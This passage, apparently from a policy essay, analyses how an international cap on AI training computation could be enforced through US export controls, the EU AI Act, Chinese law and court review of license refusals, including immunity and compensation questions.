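The rule still applies after the original sale. If a data center later starts supplying that much power to such companies, its owner or operator needs a license even if the chips have never moved, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get one. If a data center can't or won't identify its customers, an exporter has to resolve the matter before shipping.

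This is the closest current American law comes to licensing the use of installed chips. Unlike Aguirre's scheme, it bases a license on who the customer is rather than on how many operations a run takes, and it relies on companies' records instead of meters.

Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The department had also urged Congress to extend its authority through a Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. Requiring a lock on a chip that physically leaves the country seems legally safer, because the department would be regulating an actual export.

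The larger problem is that export law doesn't cover chips that American companies install at home. Export controls could put locks on the rest of the world's imported chips while leaving most of the world's AI computing capacity, which is American, unlocked. Other governments would hardly regard that as a shared limit. The department also couldn't let the international office decide for it. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that a federal agency can't delegate its decisions to an outside body unless Congress has allowed it. The department could ask for the office's advice, but it would have to make the decision itself.

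### The European Union and China

The EU already has a threshold that it can change without a new law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can amend this threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member governments can block within three months, or six if they ask for more time. Scholefield and colleagues point out that two American measures had similar arrangements. The 2023 executive order let the Secretary of Commerce revise its threshold, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have given a state agency that power.

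The AI Act would be a good template for updating a limit, because the elected bodies set the rule and can block the executive's changes to the number. Their objection period would fit within the six months between formal notice and a new limit under the Montreal procedure, if the Commission acted promptly. An EU regulation also binds companies in every member state directly, without 27 national statutes.

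Under the EU AI Act, training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only brings duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The developer doesn't need permission and can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission could move the threshold to 10^26 by delegated act, but it couldn't turn the threshold into a ban, because delegated acts may change only non-essential parts of a law. The Act also exempts military systems and most research and development before a model reaches the market. An international training limit would therefore need a new EU regulation, plus national laws for military clusters.

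In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties. The constitution has no general rule on whether a ratified treaty becomes domestic law. Under some Chinese statutes, mostly on civil and commercial matters, a treaty prevails if it conflicts with the statute. For chemical weapons, the government issued its own regulations on controlled chemicals. It would probably issue regulations for computation too, and it could then lower the limit by administrative order, faster than the United States or the European Union could.

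Sending readings abroad may be more difficult. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether an international office would count as such a body, so the implementing rules should authorise the reports in advance. If officials had to approve each transfer, Beijing could stop the readings without openly leaving the treaty. Chinese negotiators also have a legal worry, because *Medellin* shows that American courts may decline to enforce an international ruling even when the president wants to comply.

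### What a refused company could do

If the office refused further computation for a run and rejected the company's internal appeal, a company that still believed the readings were wrong would first want to know the reasons and the evidence. In the American case *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind-farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. An AI company could probably demand the readings on the same basis, though not secret intelligence that had prompted the inquiry.

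To challenge a refusal in court, a company would need someone to sue. If a US agency had issued the refusal in its own name, the company could normally ask a federal court to decide whether the agency had acted reasonably and within the statute. The company would have much less recourse if the agency had refused under export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review.

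If the office had refused the license directly, the company probably could not sue it in an American court. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from suit unless it waives its immunity. In 2016 an American appeals court applied this immunity to a suit by Haitians seeking compensation for a cholera epidemic linked to UN peacekeepers. An agency outside the UN might have less protection, since the Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that some international organisations can be sued over commercial activities, as foreign governments can. But refusing a license is regulation, so the office would probably be immune either way.

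European courts have avoided the problem of immunity by reviewing the local measures that carry out an international body's decisions. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled an EU regulation that froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism list. The Security Council had required the freeze, but the EU had given Kadi neither the evidence nor a fair chance to contest it. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. An office that gave no reasons could expect similar rulings against the laws that carry out its decisions. Chinese companies would be less likely to win such rulings, because China's administrative courts don't hear challenges to acts of state in defense and foreign affairs.

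A company that wins in court might still be unable to restart its chips. If a license needs five of seven signatures, an American judge can order the American key holder to sign but has no power over the other six. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require all key holders to accept the outcome of a common appeal.

A company might get compensation if the office wrongly refused it permission. If the refusal was correct, the company would have a poor claim, since governments don't normally compensate companies for the cost of obeying a general limit, and the chips could still do other work. At the rental prices for Astra's chips, a wrongful refusal that idled 100,000 of them for ten days would cost $60 million to $84 million. Five of those in a year would approach the IAEA's entire regular budget.

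The office could hardly pay such claims itself. The 1998 Act makes the US government liable in its own courts for certain losses that international inspectors cause, including some from the disclosure of trade secrets, and lets the government try to recover the money afterward. A similar clause would give a company a defendant that can pay and isn't immune from suit. The government would also have a financial reason to question a doubtful refusal before it took effect, though other members might suspect it of using its liability as an excuse to protect its own companies.
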